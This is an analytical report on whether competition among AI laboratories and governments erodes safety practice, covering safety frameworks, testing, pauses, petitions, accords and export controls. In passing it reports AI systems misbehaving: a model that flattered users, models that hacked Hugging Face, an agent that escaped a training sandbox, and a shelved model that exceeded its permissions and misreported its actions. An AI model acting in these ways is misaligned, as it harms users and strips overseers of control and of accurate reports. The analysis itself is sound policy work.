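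Share prices reflect expected profits, so investors had become less confident that the spending would pay off soon, or less willing to wait. The larger fall in chip shares suggests that they were especially worried about future orders. But Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) gives several reasons for the fall, including fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Those fears were unrelated to whether the models were improving, and the best ones continued to improve through the autumn.

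The fall also does not show that laboratories ran short of money. A company worth $1,000 billion can raise $10 billion by selling 1% of itself. If its value drops by 12%, it has to sell 1.14%, which is only slightly more. A loss-making laboratory is in danger if investors stop buying at any reasonable price, and an index does not measure whether they have. Alphabet and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of the profits from their other businesses, so a long slump would hurt OpenAI sooner than it hurt them. It might also reduce the number of laboratories at the frontier and make those short of cash more desperate to release something.

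## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

We can learn more about how a company handles safety from its safety rules, and from when it changed them or delayed a model, than from economic data, which cannot show whether it skipped a safety test. The table lists the main decisions for which there is some evidence, each with the competition that people involved named or that the circumstances suggest.

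| Decision | Effect on safety | Competition | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reserves the right to follow a less careful rival, 2025 | Allows weaker safeguards | Capability, implied by the rule itself | Strict rules at one company may achieve little |
| Anthropic drops a promise about training, 2026 | A firm commitment becomes conditional | Capability, named by an executive | Some safeguards were beyond any one company |
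| OpenAI shortens safety tests, 2025 | Less time to find dangers | Capability, named by anonymous insiders | Automated tests are faster |
| OpenAI withholds compute from a safety team, 2023–24 | Less safety research | Adoption, implied by the team's leader | Scarce chips; disputes among managers |
| OpenAI releases a flattering model, 2025 | Testers' doubts overruled | Adoption, named by nobody | No test for flattery |
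| OpenAI pauses training, 2026 | More care | Capability, named as a cost | Scarce chips; keeping staff; legal promises |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | More care | None | Customers would dislike the model too |

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

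The framework has an exception for competition. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own, but only if:

- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change; and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to support this claim.

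When the danger is misuse, there is a reasonable argument for the exception. Suppose 100 criminals want help with cyberattacks and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. Without a rival, weakening the safeguards to stop only 30 would let 60 more succeed. But if a rival offers an equally capable model that stops only one criminal in five, and everyone OpenAI turns away tries it, then 82 succeed with the strict safeguards and 94 with the weaker ones, a difference of only 12.

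The argument fails if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control. A rival's carelessness with its own model doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape. If each model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The exception doesn't distinguish between these dangers, although its first condition should rule out weaker safeguards against escape.

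The third condition prevents OpenAI from undercutting its rival on safety, as teams do in the basic race model. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above the level of one careless company. A rival can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers should consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce when this changes their answer.

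Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar provisions. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said more vaguely that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

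In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Its new policy committed it to delaying development only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone while its competitors sped ahead.

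This is the clearest case of racing pressure in the table, because a senior executive gave competition as a reason for weakening a specific commitment. Anthropic also argued that no company could achieve the strictest security in the old policy without government help, which would have been true even without rivals. And a weaker promise does not prove that Anthropic tested any particular model less. But if two laboratories in a close race both adopted the new condition, and each believed that the other's unreleased models were ahead, neither would have to wait.

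In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was revising it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but OpenAI was still rewriting it when it announced that Astra might already have reached that level. That could be a sign of haste, or the model may have improved faster than the company expected.

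### Less time and less compute for safety

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied for the company that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

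Both accounts may be right. In the Preparedness Framework, published that same month, OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often because new reasoning methods added abilities with less training. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower, deeper examinations from time to time. A small update needs less testing than a new model, but automation can't make up for all of the lost time, since a human tester may need weeks to think of a dangerous use that no existing test covers. Better methods made frequent releases possible, but OpenAI chose to make them, and competition may be why.

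In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligence 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Even if it had kept the promise, safety's share would have shrunk as the company acquired more compute. After a tenfold increase, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

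Leike's complaint about products suggests that the adoption competition was one reason the team lost compute, since chips serving customers cannot run safety experiments at the same time. But the team may also have lost some compute because its leaders had lost influence after the board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had at first supported the dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered without seeing OpenAI's internal compute allocations.

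### Pleasing users

A clearer test of the adoption competition came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its scores were good and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model was specifically for flattery.

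OpenAI did not blame a rival. A chatbot company with no competitors might also train its model on users' ratings, because people use a product more when they enjoy it. Competition makes those ratings more valuable, since dissatisfied users can go elsewhere, but how much competition mattered in this case is unknown. A rule that delayed every company's models by a month might have given the testers more time to persuade their managers, but it would not have changed what users liked.

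The quick withdrawal also shows that competition for users can push a company to correct a problem. Users noticed the flattery because it was so crude, and they ridiculed it in public. A milder version might have pleased them for months and done more harm.

In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic version of ChatGPT that some users wanted. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) reports that the decision followed concerns from staff and investors. The company's age checks made too many mistakes, and advisers warned that the chatbot could become a "suicide coach". OpenAI also wanted to concentrate on other business, so it may not have given up much that it still valued. Still, the case shows that investors don't always push a company towards more users and less caution.

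### Why OpenAI slowed down in 2026

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, delayed its later models more than its next one. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had restarted its large training run on 28 August, after setting stricter security requirements. It also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had announced only two weeks earlier that Astra might be Critical, and it released the model within days of confirming it.

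OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted some loss in the adoption competition but did not let Astra fall far behind in the capability competition.

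A second pause followed in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company's claim that it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not say what the cost was. If the claim is true, the company felt racing pressure and resisted it, at least for a while. It might also have had other reasons to pause:

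- **Scarce chips.** Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training could free chips for customers, which would reduce its cost. This can't explain the first pause, which came before Astra's release.
- **A disappointing training run.** 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports a suspicion among internet users that laboratories might use safety to excuse poor results, at a time when OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its growth. OpenAI's decision to restart its large run in August makes this less likely, because a company has little reason to resume a failed run.
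- **Keeping staff.** Several people responsible for safety or ethics, including Heidecke, had recently left. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have gone without a pause.
- **Legal promises.** State attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about its safety and security decisions when it restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).
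- **Fear of the government.** In June the Trump administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced Anthropic to remove them from public access, as the Center for American Progress describes. Any laboratory could see what might happen if its models alarmed officials.

Most of these motives are compatible with sincere concern about safety. The wish to keep staff also fits Amodei's "race to the top", in which competition for researchers makes laboratories more careful.

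### The model that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra would have been OpenAI's next major release, in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse in two alignment tests. One measured whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. These failures are worse together, because a user may not find out that an agent has exceeded its permissions if it also gives a misleading account of what it did.

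OpenAI's decision not to release the model is good evidence that a laboratory can resist racing pressure, since a company that always put speed first would have released it. It is weaker evidence that the pressure is small, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. The decision might have been much harder if OpenAI's best model had been a year old and Anthropic had just overtaken it.

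There was also a commercial reason to hold the model back. A business that lets an agent handle its email and payments does not want the agent to go beyond its instructions. Customers would eventually have noticed the problem, as they would with a travel assistant that books the wrong flights, and some would have left. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how companies handle dangers that customers never see, such as a small chance that a model helps a stranger make a weapon.

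Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not make such decisions. The objection is stronger if competition matters, because the company then has to weigh the public's safety against its own competitive position in each decision.

In his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that laboratories spend much too little on safety, even from a selfish point of view. He expects that moving resources into alignment would increase their sales, because customers would use the models more widely. If he is right, some of the shortfall comes from bad judgement rather than racing pressure, and a company could correct it without waiting for its rivals. Managers in a race may be more likely to make this mistake, because they can see a rival's new model more easily than the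 customers they might have gained later.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 carries more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements. But a prospectus also lists anything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from such lawsuits, so a warning about competition is not evidence that Anthropic skipped a test. Anthropic also discloses delayed releases, which are more informative because they have already happened, although the prospectus does not show how much business Anthropic lost as a result.

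### Employees who blame the race

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

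The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An early count found these shares of staff:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers are rough figures from LinkedIn. Most employees did not sign the petition, but many who didn't may not work on frontier models, and some may never have seen it. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

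The signatories' statements mostly concern the capability competition. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever is willing to "move fastest and accept the most risk". Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described a race towards rapidly self-improving AI that nobody will quit unilaterally. In the statements Mowshowitz quotes, nobody blames investors or the contest for users, but several signatories mention countries as well as companies.

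The petition's signers know the laboratories from the inside, and their agreement across rival companies is impressive. However, the petition describes a general pressure and does not identify a test that anyone skipped because of it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so it was not a revolt against management. A company that wants common rules, or an excuse for moving fast, has reason to welcome a statement that competition leaves it little choice.

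Axios compared the laboratories' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the petition would also make sense in a trust dilemma, where each laboratory would slow down if it could check that its rivals were doing the same. Another obstacle, according to Geoff Penington of OpenAI, is that competition law may prohibit rivals from agreeing to slow down.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and went further than the petition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his statement about Anthropic and OpenAI, which said that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He gave up his job to make the point, so there is little reason to doubt that he believes it. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but thought that Anthropic was trying its best.

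The other departures are harder to interpret because Axios does not give the reasons for them. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left by August 2026 after less than a year in the job. Heidecke and two other senior people with safety or alignment experience, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, had also recently left. Achiam signed the petition after leaving his alignment post, which suggests that he worried about speed but does not explain why he left. Any of them may have left for a better job or because they were tired.

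### What the companies have asked for and agreed to

A company that is careless about safety only because of competition should welcome a rule that applies to all its rivals too. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block models that failed. The rule would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but it would control what companies release more than how fast they work in private.

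OpenAI's record is mixed. After the Hugging Face hack, it asked California for a stronger law, but the New York politician Alex Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may have had good objections to those proposals, and rules that differ from state to state are expensive to follow. But it would lose little ground to its rivals if every laboratory had to be audited, so competitive pressure alone does not explain why it would oppose such a requirement. It may just have wanted to avoid the expense and scrutiny.

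At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that he later explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree will be difficult. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

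Perplexity would be a weak measure on its own, because models can improve greatly through reinforcement learning without predicting text any better, as Anthropic's figures on its Sonnet models suggest. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Those omissions are serious in a prisoner's dilemma, since each laboratory gains by cheating. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post containing the proposal, also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. So OpenAI wants to limit one kind of rivalry while keeping another, although laboratories use the same models in both.

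The companies' main agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
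2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This could prevent some accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they should not have, and an auditor might have found the weaknesses first. The fourth layer may also help inside a company, because a safety team that loses an argument with managers can take it to the board.

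But the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and audits without speed limits do not slow the race in Gan's model. A company could pass every audit and still double its research compute. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. If companies choose their own auditors, the auditors may compete to be lenient, as the New York garages did. All six companies are American, so the accord gives them no assurance about DeepSeek or Alibaba.

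The agreement might still reduce racing pressure a little. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and if each could see that the others were paying for the same controls, none would fall behind by having them. For that to happen, the auditors' findings would have to reach each company's rivals as well as its own board.

### What outsiders do not see

Outsiders know only about company decisions that someone announced or leaked, and these may not be typical. Suppose companies decide 100 times whether to run a safety test and skip it 40 times, a rate of 40%. If half of the 60 tests they run become public but only one in eight of the skipped tests does, outsiders see 30 tests run and 5 skipped, and would conclude that companies skip 14% of tests. If journalists instead uncover half of the skipped tests and report only one in twelve of the tests that were run, outsiders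 see 20 skipped and 5 run, and would put the rate at 80%.

Nobody knows whether the known cases make AI companies look more or less careful than they are. Companies publicise their pauses, while employees who talk to reporters are more likely to be worried or angry than satisfied. OpenAI appears in most of these cases. It may be under more pressure than its rivals, but it has also published unusually detailed accounts of its own failures, and reporters cover it heavily. Google's shorter list of known incidents does not prove that Google is more careful.

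The reasons people give are uncertain too. A researcher whose manager refuses a request for chips may blame the race when the manager thought the experiment was bad. A manager may blame the race because that sounds better than admitting to impatience. People can also blame the race by honest mistake, since people in the industry often talk about competition and few see how their company reached a decision. Conversely, an executive might give a technical reason for dropping a test when the real reason was a rival's launch date.

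In November 2026, OpenAI began letting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company. OpenAI's account of its embedded assessments describes rules covering discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could improve the evidence by recording which tests a company planned before it knew a rival's release date, which it carried out, and why it dropped the rest. If several companies dropped more tests in the weeks after a rival's release than at other times, that would be much stronger evidence of racing pressure than any resignation letter.

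## What governments have done in the name of the race

Politicians cite competition even more freely than companies do, and outsiders find it just as hard to check whether competition is their real reason. The race *justifies* a measure if officials cite it as a reason, and *causes* the measure if they would not have acted without it. Virginia has exempted large data centres from sales tax since 2010. Its officials could now defend the exemption as a way to beat China, but the rivalry over AI cannot have caused it. American limits on selling AI chips to China, by contrast, would have little purpose without a rival.

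| Measure | Competition | Effect on the safety of frontier models | Did the race cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax deductions and faster permits for data centres | Investment and compute | Almost none | Partly |
| EU delay to parts of its AI Act | Investment | Almost none | Partly; technical standards were also late |
| US attempts to override state AI laws | Investment and capability | Would weaken it | Unclear; companies dislike differing rules anyway |
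| US export controls on chips | Compute | Indirect and disputed | Yes |
| Chinese tests for public chatbots | Adoption | Some, but mostly for content | No |
| US voluntary review of models before release | Capability | Slightly stronger | No; a review may cost time |
| US-China dialogue on AI | Capability | Very little so far | Partly; it is a response to shared dangers |

### Tax breaks, permits and rules on models

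A government that wants more investment in AI can make data centres cheaper to build or require less of the companies that use them. The American tax law of July 2025 makes them cheaper by letting a company deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year it starts using them. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and pays tax at 21% saves $2.1 billion at once, instead of $420 million a year for five years. If the company's cost of capital is 10% a year, getting the saving early is worth about $350 million, equivalent to a 3.5% discount on the chips. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, halving the price of compute changed a 19% risk of disaster by only one or two percentage points, so a discount this small should hardly affect the risk. The deduction also covers tractors and printing presses, and Congress had passed a similar one in 2017, so AI was not the main reason for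 it.

In the same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Hurried permits may harm rivers or neighbourhoods, but they do not change what a laboratory must do before releasing a model.

The EU has changed its rules on AI itself, though mostly not those on frontier models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models would still have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The delay may hurt job applicants whom faulty software rejects, but it doesn't reduce the testing OpenAI must do. The Commission proposed it to make Europe more competitive, and because the technical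 standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

American attempts to override state law could do more damage. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If the ban had survived, California could not have enforced SB 53, which became law that September, and no federal law would have taken its place. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force, but legislators who want a stricter law now have to expect a lawsuit.

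Companies that sell in fifty states would want a single set of rules even without competition from China. Supporters of the ban on state laws could have achieved that by proposing a federal safety law to replace them. They proposed no replacement, so some of them evidently wanted fewer rules as well.

### Did California's law drive laboratories away?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, though California should have begun to lose laboratories by now if laws like these drove them away. Investors do not seem to mind the law much either. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in September 2026.

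However, these laws are a weak test, because they require little of companies. New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and California's law requires it within 15 days. A company also could not avoid the RAISE Act by leaving New York, because the act covers models built elsewhere and offered in the state.

The EU provides a somewhat better test because its law requires more. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and ChatGPT is still available there. Companies sometimes keep a product out of a strict market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation, but it did not move a laboratory.

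### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes the idea that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety rules, which he calls the *Regulation Sacrifice*. Its supporters believe that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, came close to saying this in September 2026, when he warned that "we'll lose the race to China" if Congress rushes to "hyper-regulate" AI, according to KSL.

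According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A lead won by deregulating will last.
2. Regulation slows development a lot.
3. Racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer on balance.

Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that repeals a rule to get ahead may therefore lose its lead within a year and still be without the rule. This reply is weaker if self-improving AI could make even a brief lead decisive.

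On the second point, Abiri relies largely on research into environmental rules. One cited review, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. But the studies that Oates reviewed suggest that polluting factories avoid areas with strict rules. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. That is hard to reconcile with AI, where the United States has looser rules than the EU and attracts far more money. But Europe also has less venture capital and more expensive electricity, so the comparison does not show that regulation keeps investors away.

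The third objection is the most persuasive. Abiri considers three periods. In the near term, the main dangers are cyberattacks and disinformation on a huge scale. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term laboratories may build AGI that nobody can control. In each period, a country's own unsafe models endanger it. In the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, for example, an American company's models attacked another American company without any help from China. If every country drops its safeguards because it fears the others, all of them become more vulnerable.

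One reply is that some rules cost a lot and do little for safety. Suppose a reporting rule costs laboratories $20 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year, half its cost. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the same rule prevents an average of $1 billion a year, 50 times its cost. People who disagree about such a rule may be disagreeing about how bad an accident could be.

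A rule can also cover the wrong models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which by Kaplan's account leaves out most of the Claude models released in 2026. The law may therefore cover a mediocre model that took a lot of compute and miss a better one that took less. Abiri defends "well-designed" rules, which leaves room to repeal badly designed ones, but anyone who wants to repeal a rule on these grounds has to show that it does little good. Johnson's warning about China doesn't show this, because it applies to any rule that takes time to follow, whether the rule is useful or not.

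### How the chip controls work

American export controls allow some sales of AI chips to China, but sellers must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS measures chips partly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832.

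Since January 2026, BIS has decided case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. Nvidia's H200 is under this limit, but its newer Blackwell chips, with a TPP of around 36,000, are not. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026), the exporter must also confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and the importer must vet its own customers.

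The controls have changed often, partly because buyers found ways around them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States begins broad controls on advanced chips for China |
| November 2023 | Chinese-owned companies need a licence even outside China |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
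| January 2026 | BIS opens the way for H200 sales to China |
| May 2026 | BIS restates the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies |

Quartz (2026) reports that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule may have allowed Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips there without a licence. BIS replied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that such sales had needed a licence since 2023.

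A Chinese company that could not buy chips could still rent them from a data centre abroad, which the November rule is meant to stop. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Leading laboratories train models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so a small Chinese business can still rent what it needs, but a frontier laboratory cannot without a licence. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

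The rule's timing had other reasons besides rivalry. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Members of Congress had also been calling for tighter controls.

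The only part of the November rule that directly concerns models formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including controls on exporting the weights of some advanced models. *Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The government had not been enforcing these controls, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it removes one way to stop dangerous models from spreading.

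### Time for safety, or a reason to hurry

Export controls do not require laboratories to test their models. Amodei argues that the controls help safety because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. But the extra time helps only if laboratories use it for safety, and President Trump does not want them to slow down. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and accusing those who want to of trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

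Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a lead for another reason. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. A better model may well help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. But if the defence depends on staying ahead, a laboratory that slows down weakens it, so this argument adds to the pressure to race.

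Critics of the controls worry that they push China to develop its own chips faster. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, although he thinks China's chips are many years behind. Lifting the controls now might not stop China's chip programme, even if the controls did a lot to start it.

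Building chip factories faster is not careless in itself, but a laboratory with too few chips may use nearly all of them to catch up and leave few for safety research, as the laggard sometimes does in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese laboratories have done this.

The other worry is that China will distrust safety talks with a government that is trying to deprive it of chips. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, so Bessent's department was writing a new restriction while he prepared talks with China on AI safety. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The meeting still went ahead, which shows that China will discuss AI despite the controls, but it is unknown whether China would have agreed to more without them. Analysts in CNA's *Warm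 embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

### How China promotes AI and regulates it

In 2025, China set ambitious targets for spreading AI, but it had already been regulating chatbots for two years. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and file it with the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. A technical standard from 2024 describes some of the tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

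The process delayed companies, at least at first. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. By the end of 2024, though, companies had registered 302 services. The rule applied to all of Baidu's Chinese competitors, and ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so Baidu lost few domestic users by waiting. A country that allows foreign chatbots can limit such losses by applying its rule to them too.

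These rules do less for the safety of frontier models than one might expect from the number of registrations. Much of the testing is for political content, including content that might undermine the state. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an accident like OpenAI's, which began in a test environment. China censored content long before anyone spoke of an AI race, and censorship probably explains more about the rules than competition does.

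Competition may have softened these rules. The first draft would have required everything a chatbot produced to be true and accurate, while the final version asks companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Regulators might have dropped the original requirement even without competition, since no chatbot could meet it.

China's deployment plan calls for safeguards against opaque models, made-up answers and discriminatory algorithms. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. At the same conference, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had a competitive reason for this appeal as well as a safety one, because China could gain customers if other countries adopted standards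 that its companies already met.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China have begun to talk about the risks of advanced AI but have not agreed to limit its development. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In September, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Those talks left out chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

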